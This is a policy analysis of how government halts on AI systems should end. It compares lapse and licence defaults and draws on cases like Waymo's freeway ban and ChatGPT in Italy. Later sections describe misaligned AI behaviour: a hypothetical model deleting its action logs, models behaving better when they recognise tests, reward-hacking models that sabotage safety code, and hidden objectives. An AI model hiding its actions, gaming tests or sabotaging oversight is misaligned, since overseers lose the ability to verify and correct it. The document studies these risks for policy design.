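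A signatory writing in Asia Times stresses that the statement, unlike the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause, is not a call for a temporary halt. The proposed ban has no end date and could be lifted only with the support of both scientists and the public, much as Japan requires both technical approval and local consent for a restart. But the statement does not specify who would certify that either criterion had been met, or who could authorize a restart.

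The scientific criterion is stricter than the standard any reactor had to meet. The NRA checks a plant against written standards, and its chairman declined to call even an approved plant safe. The statement requires agreement that superintelligence "will be done" safely, which is partly a forecast of how developers will behave. A company could apply a sound method carelessly, as TEPCO did with its security rules.

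Somebody would also have to decide whose agreement counts. Researchers at the AI companies have the best evidence and much of the expertise, but they also have the most money at stake, and including them would let the industry help certify itself. "Broad" agreement might mean two thirds of those asked or nearly all of them. An international panel like the one behind the *International AI Safety Report 2026* could report how far experts agree. That would be better than an opinion poll because the panel would have to give reasons, but someone would still have to tell it how much agreement is enough.

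Public support looks easier to measure, and some polling already exists. A commenter on *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025), a web forum post sharing the statement's text, cited a survey in which 64% wanted no superhuman AI until it was proven safe and 5% supported fast, unregulated development. But many of the 64% may be leaving the matter to experts. If so, they would accept a scientific finding of safety, and the second criterion would add little to the first.

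Niigata's survey shows the risk of relying on polls. Only 37% of respondents thought the conditions for a restart were in place, but 50% rejected keeping the plant off for good, so an official could claim public support by citing the second figure. The poll question would have to be set before anyone asked to lift the ban. AI companies could also outspend a Japanese ministry on advertising. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* criticizes AI companies for pursuing dangerous technology without "broad public consent", but it does not specify how the public would give it.

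National votes would be more accountable than polls, because each government would have to publish the scientific findings and answer for the result. But if one country voted to go ahead, people in all the others would share the danger, so its consent would mean little unless they had agreed too. Requiring every country to agree would give each a veto, and the ban might then last indefinitely. Some signatories would be content with that. Those who expect superintelligence to bring large benefits once it is safe have more reason to want a named certifier and a threshold that can be met.

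## The view that a halt should end unless it is justified again

One view is that any halt ordered by a government should lapse after a short period unless the government shows again that it is needed. Officials would have to justify keeping a system off, so its developer would no longer have to persuade them to allow a restart. By contrast, the ban proposed in the Statement on Superintelligence has no end date, and neither does an order under the AI Kill Switch Act.

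### The argument for an end date

Officials usually know little when they order a halt. Three days after the June order against Anthropic, Rozenshtein wrote that the legal authority for it was plausible but the facts behind it were murky. Weak evidence can justify a short halt without justifying a long one, because investigators should learn more during the halt.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a system has a dangerous fault, and a two-month investigation would find such a fault four times out of five. If the investigators find nothing, the chance of a fault falls to 0.04/(0.04 + 0.80), or about 5%. If the threshold for keeping the system off is 10%, the halt was justified when it began but is no longer justified after the two months.

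This argument works only if the investigation is likely to find a fault if there is one. If it would find just three faults in ten, finding nothing lowers the chance of a fault from 20% to only 15% (0.14/(0.14 + 0.80)), and the halt should continue. A model that can hide its faults from testers is therefore the hardest case for this view.

Supporters also expect halts to continue after the reasons for them have gone, because an official risks more blame for an accident than for a needlessly long halt. Public opinion may make officials more cautious still. Frazier and his co-author Lisa Klaassen cite a poll in which half of US adults said AI development should be paused.

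The record is mixed on whether halts without an end date last too long. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's order had no end date but lasted only 18 days. The FAA kept the 737 MAX grounded for twenty months, but it was still finding faults. China's longer ban on the same aircraft is a better example, though nobody has shown that the delay was political.

A halted company may also have to prove a negative. Anthropic could show that its new classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report, but not that every other technique would fail. Much of this difficulty comes from vague orders. A company can show that it has fixed a specified fault, but if it is accused only of endangering national security, it has nothing specific to disprove. This difficulty is at least as good a reason to make officials state their grounds as to give the order an end date.

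An end date also helps customers. In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, written for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Maldonado expects buyers to respond to June's sudden shutdown by splitting work between vendors and hesitating to use the best American models for critical operations. If customers knew when officials next had to decide on the halt, they could at least judge whether to wait or switch.

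Supporters conclude that the burden of proof should return to the government after a short time. But the developer usually holds the evidence, so it could hand over its logs slowly and wait for the halt to expire. A workable rule would pause the time limit while the developer was withholding anything the agency had asked for.

### Perez's proposal

Perez proposes emergency legislation that would let the agency overseeing an AI system order firms to interrupt specified activity by AI agents when necessary to prevent serious, imminent harm. The orders would go to companies that supply the infrastructure, such as those that rent out computing power, host models or run the gateways that carry agents' requests to their tools. He found no law in force that covers them.

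Each order would have to identify the activity to be stopped and limit the disruption to other users. It would state the agency's reasons, the conditions for resuming, and who may certify that they have been met. It would expire after a short period set by statute unless the agency renewed it by showing again that it was necessary, and anyone affected could have it reviewed promptly.

These requirements support one another. When the agency asks to renew a halt, a reviewer can compare its stated reasons with the evidence. The conditions for restarting let a halt end early if the developer repairs the system quickly. Prompt review protects the developer during the first period, before any renewal is due.

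Perez does not specify how short the period should be or whom the agency must satisfy when it renews an order. If the agency only has to satisfy itself, renewal could become a formality.

A short expiry is easiest to defend for the infrastructure companies that Perez has in mind, because a cloud provider cannot repair somebody else's model, and an order to it may cut off customers who have nothing to do with the danger. An order to a developer can more reasonably last until the model is repaired, since the developer can make the repair itself.

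Perez notes that the June withdrawal roughly followed the course he recommends, though no statute required it. The comparison is generous because Lutnick published no conditions and faced no deadline. A sixty-day limit would not have affected the 18-day halt. But a fourteen-day limit would have required Lutnick to justify the order again by 26 June, the day he let selected institutions use Mythos 5, and to explain why Fable 5 should stay off.

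### A deadline before the halt

Maldonado would also set time limits, but her main one applies before a halt. Officials would tell the company about a jailbreak in confidence and give it a fixed period to patch its safeguards and verify the repair. They would restrict the model only if the repair failed, starting with a narrow measure such as extra safeguards around one capability. The company would get written notice, defined timelines and a way to appeal.

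Fable 5 might never have gone offline under this procedure, which suits a jailbreak that does little damage while the company works on a fix. Maldonado makes an exception for a credible risk of catastrophic harm. Halts in such cases are the most likely to be long, but she proposes no expiry date for them. An appeal could make up for the missing expiry date only if the company could use it to show that it had repaired the system since the order.

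She would also require the government to show, before restricting an American model, that the same capability is not already available in open-weight or foreign systems. Repeating this test at each renewal could be useful, because a rival may release a comparable model during the halt. The test makes sense when the concern is misuse, but much less sense when the model is misaligned, since having other capable models available is no reason to run one that is pursuing its own aims.

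### Sixty days under the Clean Air Act

Congress has already put a time limit on some emergency orders against polluters. Under the Clean Air Act, part of the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can order a polluter to stop if there is an imminent and substantial danger and a lawsuit would take too long. The agency must first try to confirm that its information is accurate. The order takes effect at once and expires after 60 days unless the EPA sues before then, which extends the order by 14 days, or longer if the court agrees.

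The agency can therefore act alone for two months but then needs a judge. Adashek's *Part 1*, a history of this power, explains that under the 1977 version an order lasted only 24 hours unless the agency sued. That was hardly enough time to draft a complaint, let alone find out why a factory was leaking gas. Congress extended the limit to 60 days in 1990, which Adashek interprets as a deliberate strengthening of the power.

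The EPA used the power against the Limetree Bay oil refinery in the US Virgin Islands. On 14 May 2021, after four incidents there, it ordered the refinery to stop operating, audit parts of the plant and submit a plan for correcting the faults. The order would have expired on 13 July. On 12 July the government sued and filed an agreement with the company. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Complaint and Reaches Agreement on Stipulation with Limetree Bay* describes the agreement, in which the company promised to eliminate the danger before restarting any part of the refinery, to install air monitors at nine sites, and to give the government and the court at least 90 days' notice of a restart.

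The deadline seems to have worked as supporters of a lapse would hope. Officials had to set out their case in a public complaint, and the restart criteria became a written agreement that anyone could read. The government's demands also continued after the refinery changed owners. According to the EPA's *Limetree Bay Terminals and Limetree Bay Refining, LLC*, the new owners won it at a bankruptcy auction in December 2021, and the following March officials sent them a list of requirements to meet before restarting it.

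But this was a fairly easy case. The company had no plans to restart the refinery at the time, so no judge had to decide whether it could run unrepaired.

### The drilling moratorium of 2010

A case from the Gulf of Mexico shows that an end date alone is not enough. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling platform killed eleven people and started a huge oil spill. On 28 May Interior Secretary Ken Salazar suspended the drilling of new deepwater wells for six months. Hornbeck Offshore Services, whose vessels supply drilling platforms, sued on 7 June, and other companies joined the lawsuit.

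The judge blocked the moratorium on 22 June. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Order and Reasons* (2010) noted that the government's report did not explain how long its recommended safety measures would take, so nobody had shown why the halt should last six months. Eight of the experts consulted for the report had publicly disagreed with a blanket moratorium. The draft they reviewed would have covered only exploratory wells deeper than 1,000 feet, but the final order applied to new wells in more than 500 feet of water. According to Perez, the judge also faulted officials for assuming that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed.

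Salazar withdrew the moratorium and issued a second one with the same effect in July. In February 2011, the judge ruled that this was contempt of court (*Hornbeck Offshore Services, LLC v. Salazar*, Environmental Law Reporter, 2011). Perez explains that an appeals court reversed the contempt finding because the injunction had covered only the first moratorium.

An AI agency could get round a lapse in the same way, by letting one order expire and issuing another the next day on the same evidence. To prevent this, a statute would have to require fresh evidence both for renewals and for any new order against the same system.

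The moratorium's costs outlasted both orders. Perez cites a 2018 study by Amanda Hale that put the losses at roughly 60,000 Gulf Coast jobs and found that deepwater permits fell by about 71%. Drilling rigs left the Gulf, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. The spill itself and stricter rules may account for some of this. Still, ending a halt on time does not bring back customers and equipment that left during it, which favours a period much shorter than six months.

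The fall in permits also shows that an expiry date may not end a halt in practice. Once a moratorium ends, a company still cannot drill without a permit, so officials can prolong the halt by being slow to issue one. AI developers need no such permit and could restart as soon as a halt lapsed, so a lapse would be more effective at ending a halt on AI than one on drilling, but also more dangerous.

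### If the agency is slow

The main objection is that a dangerous system could restart just because an official missed a deadline. Environmental groups defended the drilling moratorium by arguing that a halt should last as long as the investigation. Earthjustice's *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf* quotes its attorney David Guest, who compared the moratorium to grounding a type of airliner after a crash for six months "or however long it took to determine the cause".

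A halt can still last a long time under a lapse rule. If the grounding of the 737 MAX had expired every 60 days, the FAA would have had to renew it ten times. It could easily have justified each renewal while the aircraft was still unrepaired.

One reply to the objection is to make renewal easy. The agency might only have to show that it was still investigating and still had reason to suspect a danger. A busy agency could do that, but renewals could become so routine that the halt was open-ended in practice. A statute could instead require more at each renewal, starting with a reasonable suspicion and later requiring a tested explanation of the fault. But if the model was good at hiding the fault, the agency might be unable to explain it, and the halt could end while the danger remained.

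The halt could also lapse only in part. When the period ended, the developer's own testers or a few approved institutions might regain access to the model, while the public waited for a decision. This limits the damage from misuse, but it offers less protection against a model that might escape, because running it for even a few people could be enough to let it do so.

A third possibility is to have a court decide whether the halt continues. The agency would have to sue before the halt expired, and the halt would stay in place until the judge ruled. The system would then restart by default only if the agency failed to sue in time. Courts can act quickly; in the drilling case, the judge ruled 15 days after Hornbeck sued.

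Whoever sues has to persuade the judge. Hornbeck bore that burden because it was asking for an injunction against the halt. Under the Clean Air Act, the burden falls on the government, as supporters of a lapse want, because the government has to sue to prolong the halt.

However, the judge in the drilling case could not substitute his own judgement for the agency's. He asked whether officials had considered the relevant facts and explained their choice. Courts can therefore catch an agency that has no good reasons, but they are less able to tell whether an AI model is safe, and would depend on a competent agency for that. War on the Rocks criticises the emergency tools used in June as opaque and unpredictable, and proposes a statutory agency to review the security of AI models. Such an agency could also prepare renewals, if Congress gave it enough staff.

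### Chips that stop unless someone renews them

Some researchers would reverse the default by building controls into AI chips, so that continuing to run a model would require renewed permission. Perez cites a 2024 proposal by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for "operating licenses", under which a chip would work only with a licence key that had to be renewed periodically. In a later proposal by James Petrie and Aarne, the chip's built-in software would need occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator.

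If officials did nothing, the system would stop. As Perez points out, the value of this arrangement depends on who decides whether to renew and on what evidence. It would also affect systems that nobody suspects. If a regulator failed to renew 1% of monthly licences on time, such a system would have an 11% chance of at least one needless halt each year (1 − 0.99¹² = 0.114). A hospital or power company would need a backup during those halts.

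### One halted model under both defaults

In a hypothetical case, several hundred firms use a coding model. On 1 February 2027 an agency halts it after a monitor detects it deleting a record of its own actions. On 20 March the developer reports that it has corrected the badly written clean-up instruction that caused the deletion. The agency's specialist has left, and nobody reads the report.

If the halt lapses after 60 days, the developer may restart the model after 2 April. The firms get a safe model back if the explanation is right, but if it is wrong, they get a model that conceals what it does, even though no official decided to allow this.

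Suppose instead that the chips need a monthly licence, which the agency has withheld since February. In April the model stays off, whether or not it is safe. The developer has to find someone at the agency who will read its report.

The figures from the start of this section help compare the two defaults. The model has a 20% chance of a dangerous fault, and a review would find such a fault four times out of five. Running the model brings a benefit of 10 if it is safe and a loss of 90 if it is not. If the agency reviews the case and allows a restart only when it finds no fault, the expected value is 0.80 × 10 − 0.04 × 90 = 4.4. Restarting without a review is worth 0.80 × 10 − 0.20 × 90 = −10, and leaving the model off is worth zero.

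If the agency were equally likely to miss its deadline under both defaults, the licence would be better, because a suspicion strong enough to justify a halt still justifies it if nobody has investigated. The case for a lapse therefore depends on the deadline making the agency review more cases in time. In the table, the agency is assumed to review 95% of cases in time when a halt is about to lapse, but only 40% when the model stays off anyway.

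| Default | Loss of 90 if unsafe | Loss of 990 if unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Lapse: model restarts if nobody acts | 3.68 | −9.50 |
| Licence: model stays off if nobody acts | 1.76 | 0.00 |

Letting the halt lapse is better with the smaller loss, as long as the agency misses fewer than about 18% of its deadlines. With the larger loss, a restart is too risky even after a clean review, so a lapse can only do harm.

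A legislature could let halts of ordinary systems expire by default, but require approval before restarting any system that might cause a catastrophe. Officials would be tempted to call every danger catastrophic. To prevent that, the statute could require the agency to convince a court within 60 days of the halt that the system poses such a risk. The system would stay off until the court ruled.

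## Whether restart criteria can be written and tested for AI

The comparison between the two defaults assumed that a review would find a dangerous fault four times out of five. Reviewers can approach that rate only if someone has written down what they must establish and a test can establish it. Both conditions have been easy to meet for some halted AI services, but current tests mostly can't establish what reviewers need to know about a model that may be hiding its aims.

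### Six criteria and the evidence for them

The restarts of aircraft, reactors and AI systems suggest six criteria for restarting a halted system. The FAA applied most of them in some form to the 737 MAX.

| Criterion | Evidence that would meet it | Evidence that would not |
|---|---|---|
| The cause is understood | Engineers can produce the fault on purpose and make it vanish by removing the supposed cause | An explanation that fits the logs |
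| The repair works | The system passes the original case and new variants that the repair team has not seen | The system passes the one case that led to the halt |
| Related faults have been sought | A record of where reviewers looked, and how many deliberately planted faults they found | A statement that they found nothing else |
| Monitoring is in place | The share of staged incidents that the monitor caught, and how quickly | A week without alerts |
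| The return is staged | A pass mark for each stage, set beforehand, and enough use to reveal the fault | A list of dates |
| A second halt is ready | A timed drill that stops the system and everything it has started | A written procedure |

Anthropic deliberately produced break-outs in its experiment with flawed training environments. This is partial evidence that such flaws caused the real break-outs, but the experiment did not show that better environments would have prevented them.

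The rarer a fault is, the more clean test runs are needed to check that a repair worked. An unrepaired system that fails on average once in 1,000 runs still has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 runs in a row (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.37). Requiring about 3,000 clean runs lowers that chance to 5%. Outsiders cannot do this calculation when a success rate is published without the number of attempts, as it was for the classifier that preceded Fable 5's return.

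Planting faults helps test how thorough a search is, because a thorough search and a careless one can both find nothing. If reviewers catch only 12 of 20 planted faults, and those faults resemble real ones, the reviewers have probably missed some real ones too.

### ChatGPT in Italy

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and the company blocked access from Italy.

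The Garante then published its conditions for the service's return in *ChatGPT* (2023), with a deadline of 30 April. OpenAI had to explain on its website how it used personal data, show Italians this notice before they signed up, and make them declare that they were adults. It could no longer claim that its contract with users entitled it to train on their data, and had to rely on their consent or its legitimate interest instead. It also had to give people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, a way to object to the use of their data and to have false statements about them corrected.

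OpenAI said it had met the conditions, and ChatGPT was available again on 28 April, 29 days after the order. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2023) describes some of the changes, such as a page explaining to users and non-users what personal data OpenAI used to train its models.

Officials could check nearly all of these conditions by opening the website. Only the condition on false statements concerned what the model produced, and the Garante accepted deletion where correction was technically impossible. It also set a modest test for the return. It wrote that the order would no longer be urgent once OpenAI complied, and it kept investigating whether the company had broken the law.

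Some conditions were due only after the service returned. OpenAI had until 15 May to run an information campaign in the Italian media, until 31 May to submit a plan for verifying users' ages, and until 30 September to have the age checks working. According to PPC Land, the Garante later found that the company had not carried out the campaign. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a new six-month campaign. According to Chiara (2025), the company broke EU data protection rules including those on accuracy, the legal basis for using data, and reporting data breaches.

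A court in Rome annulled that decision on 18 March 2026. According to PPC Land, the judge ruled that the Garante no longer had the power to decide the case because Ireland's data protection authority had become OpenAI's lead regulator in February 2024. The court did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law or neglected the campaign, and those questions now fall, at least in principle, to the Irish authority. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that the only fine in the European record has not survived.

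Within weeks, OpenAI made the changes that the Garante required before ChatGPT could return. The Garante could enforce the later conditions only while it had authority over the company, and it lost that authority. An agency that lets a system restart on a promise should therefore check that it will still be able to enforce the promise when it falls due.

### Driverless taxis in California

The fault in a driverless car usually lies in how it behaves on the road, so nobody can confirm a repair by reading a website. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for these cars, so it has a permit system under which they can return to the road.

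On 2 October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and service. The *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists among the grounds that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. The suspension had no set length and would end only when Cruise had met the requirements "to the department's satisfaction". The department told Cruise what steps to take but, as Courthouse News reported, did not make them public.

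Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver, so it could have gathered evidence that the problem was fixed. But its driverless taxis never returned, and General Motors stopped funding the business in December 2024. Because the steps were private, outsiders cannot tell whether Cruise failed to meet them or gave up on them for commercial reasons.

The charge of misrepresentation also called for evidence beyond a retest of the software, because no test shows that a company has become candid. An agency can at least rely less on the company's word, for instance by taking records directly from the vehicles.

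Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, returned to freeway driving after a repair, but the problem came back. According to Waymo's filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), its cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix on six occasions in April 2026. A company committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how it handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The committee restricted freeway driving again, this time until the company had found and dealt with the root causes.

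Waymo attributed the fault to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The "and/or" leaves some doubt about how well Waymo understood the cause. It began installing new software on 16 June and, according to the filing, started returning to freeways on 25 June. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) puts the return in late July, perhaps because Waymo restored the service gradually.

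On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways on 11 November. A DMV spokesperson, quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, stressed that the incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions". Waymo itself decided in June that its cars were ready, but the DMV will make that decision this time.

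To return, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and the other road situations they are meant to handle. This requirement covers more than the fault that led to the ban, much as the FAA's review of the 737 MAX did. But the published conditions contain no pass mark, and Potter notes that the department has given no timeline. The DMV could have published a figure, such as the number of construction zones the cars must drive through without entering a closed lane. If they used to make that error once in every 2,000 zones, Waymo would need about 6,000 zones without one to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen.

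Waymo also suspended driverless freeway trips outside California. Five areas had offered them, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. On 19 November the company filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where police direct traffic by hand. It had finished the intersection update on 6 November but was still working on the update for closed lanes, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported on 30 November that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles.

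Waymo had similar trouble with school buses, which its cars sometimes passed illegally while children were getting on or off. Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes a software fix installed in November 2025 "following successful validation". Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its cars now did better than human drivers in such situations. It also reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, counted five more incidents that month after the update. A year later NHTSA began investigating whether the fix had failed. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

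Waymo and the school district may both have been right, since a car can pass school buses illegally less often than human drivers do and still do it regularly. Before the tests, the restart authority has to choose whether to compare the car with human drivers or set a fixed limit on violations. Otherwise, the developer can pick whichever standard its system meets.

Still, officials learned that these repairs had fallen short, because cars enter closed lanes and pass buses in public view. Waymo can also collect evidence safely by testing cars on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel, which Potter says it is still doing. A car also drives the same way whether or not it is being monitored.

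### Models that recognise tests

That last advantage may disappear when a developer has halted a model because it might be misaligned. The hypothetical coding model, for example, deleted a record of its own actions, supposedly because of a badly written clean-up instruction. Engineers can run the model thousands of times with the instruction and thousands without it, and count the deletions. If the deletions stop when the instruction is removed, that would support the explanation, but they would also stop if the model had deleted the record to hide something and now recognised that it was in a test.

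Models can often tell when they are being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models which were which. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Models have become much more capable since then, so today's may well do better.

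In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about written rules against covert action before it acted. Covert action included withholding or distorting information that mattered to a task. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training material, the rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4%.

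A restart authority with a pass mark of 1% would have approved that repair. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that it acted covertly less often when it believed this than when it did not. They could not rule out that this awareness explained part of the improvement. Reviewers can rely on a model's reasoning to reveal such awareness only while that reasoning is honest, which is one reason Anthropic's accidental training on model reasoning matters.

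Suppose a model misbehaves in one of every 1,000 real runs, but recognises nine out of ten tests and always behaves well in those. It then misbehaves in only one of every 10,000 tests, so the developer needs about 30,000 clean test runs to reach the confidence that 3,000 would give if the model recognised none of them. If the model recognises every test, no number of test runs is enough.

### Repairs that hold only in places

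Even when a model is not trying to deceive anyone, a repair may work only in the situations its developers trained and tested. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in real Anthropic coding environments where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained, such as cooperating with malicious users and reasoning about harmful goals.

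The researchers then applied ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts. Afterwards the model behaved well in chat-like tests but was still misaligned when it worked as an agent. A certifier who tested only conversations would have passed it. Safety training on a wider range of situations worked better, as did preventing the cheating.

Anthropic had a similar experience when it tried to improve how older Claude models behaved in a test built on fictional dilemmas. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) compares several kinds of training. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its test score but not its results in separate audits. Training it to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, a rather different task, reduced its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and stories about AIs behaving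 well, also helped.

If an agency publishes the exact restart test, a developer can train on similar cases and pass without repairing much. The agency would do better to publish the behaviour it wants and the pass mark, keep the test cases secret, and add an audit of a different kind. Improvement on cases very unlike the training material is stronger evidence of repair, because practice is less likely to explain it.

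It still does not prove that the repair will hold everywhere. Writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, Lindsey concluded in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

### Looking inside the model

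Reviewers could avoid some of these problems by examining the model's internals instead of relying on its behaviour. To test this, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers. They then asked four teams to find worrying behaviour without telling them what to look for.

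Three teams found the planted objective, using a mixture of interpretability, searches of the training data and tests of behaviour. The fourth team could question the model but had no access to its weights or training data, and it did not find the objective. Four teams and one planted objective are too few to give a reliable detection rate. But the result supports giving a certifier much more access than an ordinary customer has, and an agency could use the same method to check its own auditors.

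Lindsey's update gives a more cautious view of how far interpretability can go. The team had found it difficult to explain neural networks completely and was shifting towards safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. It had made more progress with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on them. The team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A restart authority could reasonably treat a warning from them as grounds for keeping a model off, but should give less weight to the absence of one.

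### When AI helps to produce the evidence

A developer may use AI to write the tests, run them and summarise the logs. If the halted model or a close relative did any of this work, the fault that was supposed to be repaired could also affect the evidence that the repair worked.

MacDiarmid and colleagues asked an experimental model that had learned to cheat to work on code for their safety research, including a tool for detecting cheating. It tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. The researchers had steered the model towards cheating, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a commercial model would do the same.

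A certifier can reduce the risk by asking which models handled the evidence and by having people or an unrelated model redo part of it. If a model had spoilt 12% of a large set of test files, someone who checked 25 at random would have a 96% chance of opening at least one spoilt file (1 − 0.88²⁵), but would still have to notice what was wrong with it. An unrelated model helps less if both models learned from similar data and miss the same errors.

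### Returning without certainty

Regulators also let aircraft and reactors return to service without certainty that they are safe. The FAA let the 787 fly again before investigators knew why its batteries had failed, and the chairman of Japan's nuclear regulator would not call an approved plant safe. No regulator has ever had proof that a system has no faults left, and requiring it for AI would keep every halted model off permanently.

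Critics of strict criteria can add that developers know just as little about the models already in use. If nobody can prove that those models are aligned, it seems inconsistent to require proof only for the halted one.

There is usually some reason to suspect a halted model. Suppose an audit finds half of all dangerous faults and never raises a false alarm. If a model has a 2% chance of such a fault, passing the audit lowers that chance to about 1%. A halted model that starts at 20% still has an 11% chance after passing the same audit (0.10/0.90). It is therefore consistent to require more of a model caught concealing something than of one that has not been.

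Engineers also know much more about how well tests of a battery or a sea wall predict performance in real conditions. Studies of whether models recognize when they are being tested cast doubt on how well tests of a misaligned model predict its behavior in use. The comparison with aircraft justifies accepting some remaining risk, but only after someone has estimated it, and at present nobody can estimate the risk from a model's hidden aims well.

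A more practical criterion is to plan for the repair to fail, as the FAA did with the 787's battery box. A restart authority could assume that the model is still misaligned and ask how much harm it could do. Monitoring and a second halt are easier to test than the model's aims, because engineers can stage incidents and time a shutdown without having to believe anything the model produces. These tests have limits, since a monitor can miss even staged attacks, as Anthropic's did. A model that can edit two files for one customer under supervision may pass, but one that runs thousands of agents with internet access probably would not.

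### How much proof each view would accept

Supporters of developer control would accept the developer's own tests, interpreted by the staff who know the model best. One example of such evidence is OpenAI's finding that Astra never attacked the security systems around a hard task. Given Waymo's school-bus fix, they would be wise to let outsiders repeat the tests before the restart.

An agency that followed the FAA's example would want its own staff to check the cause, the repair and the search for related faults. It could accept an unknown cause if the containment was good enough. It would need access to the weights and training data, which no American agency has a general right to demand.

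Those who want more approvals for a restart than for a halt would ask for a full safety case. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet write one for models much more advanced than today's, so the most capable models would stay off unless the board accepted a safety case based on containment.

The people at risk do not have to set a technical standard. They might accept weaker evidence in return for safeguards they can inspect, or reject a system that has passed every test. The Statement on Superintelligence sets the most demanding standard.

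If a halt lapses by default, the government has to prove that the system is dangerous to keep it off. Who has the burden of proof matters little when a test can settle the question, such as whether a self-driving car still enters closed lanes. But when tests reveal little, the side that has to prove its case loses. On the same evidence, a model suspected of hiding its aims could stay off for years if its developer had to show that it was safe, or return within sixty days if the agency had to show that it was dangerous.

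## How pressure to resume affects the decision

When tests cannot show whether a halted system is safe, the restart authority has to use its judgement, and the people who want the system restarted have a strong incentive to influence that judgement.

The cost of a halt is easy to count and grows every day. BloombergQuint's *When Will Boeing 737 Max Fly Again and More Questions* reports that during the grounding of the 737 MAX, American Airlines was cancelling about 140 flights a day and Southwest about 200 on an average weekday. These losses fall on a few companies that have lobbyists and lawyers and can tell a minister exactly what another month will cost. Nobody sees the accident that a halt prevents, and the people it would have killed can't organise because they don't know who they are.

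Officials also feel pressure to keep systems halted. An official who approves a disastrous restart can expect public hearings, whereas keeping a safe system off for six extra months draws complaints mainly from its owner. In December 2019 a House committee questioned Steve Dickson, the head of the FAA, for hours about why the agency had let the 737 MAX keep flying after the first crash, although he was not yet in the job at the time.

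Suppose that running a system brings a benefit of 10 if it is safe and a loss of 90 if it is not. It should then run only when the chance of a fault is below 10%. An official who gives the benefit lost during a halt three times its proper weight acts as if the benefit were 30, and restarts the system at any chance below 30/(30 + 90), or 25%. An official who triples the loss, because an accident would also end her career, waits until the chance is below 10/(10 + 270), or about 3.6%. The two pressures would cancel out only by coincidence.

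The decision to restart should weigh the losses from the halt against the danger of restarting. Pressure to resume harms the decision when it changes the estimate of that danger, for example when engineers skip a test because there is no time to run it.

### Boeing's forecasts for the 737 MAX

Boeing always acknowledged that only the FAA could end the American grounding, but it kept announcing when it expected the agency to act. In its October 2019 results, Boeing (2019) assumed that regulators would start approving the aircraft's return before the end of the year. On 11 November, Boeing's *737 MAX Progress Report* (2019) repeated this timeline and added that deliveries to airlines could begin in December.

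A forecast like this puts pressure on a regulator even if the company requests nothing. Airlines and investors plan around the date, and if it passes without approval, the agency looks responsible for the delay. Boeing may have been thinking mainly of its investors, since it was still building 42 aircraft a month that it could not deliver.

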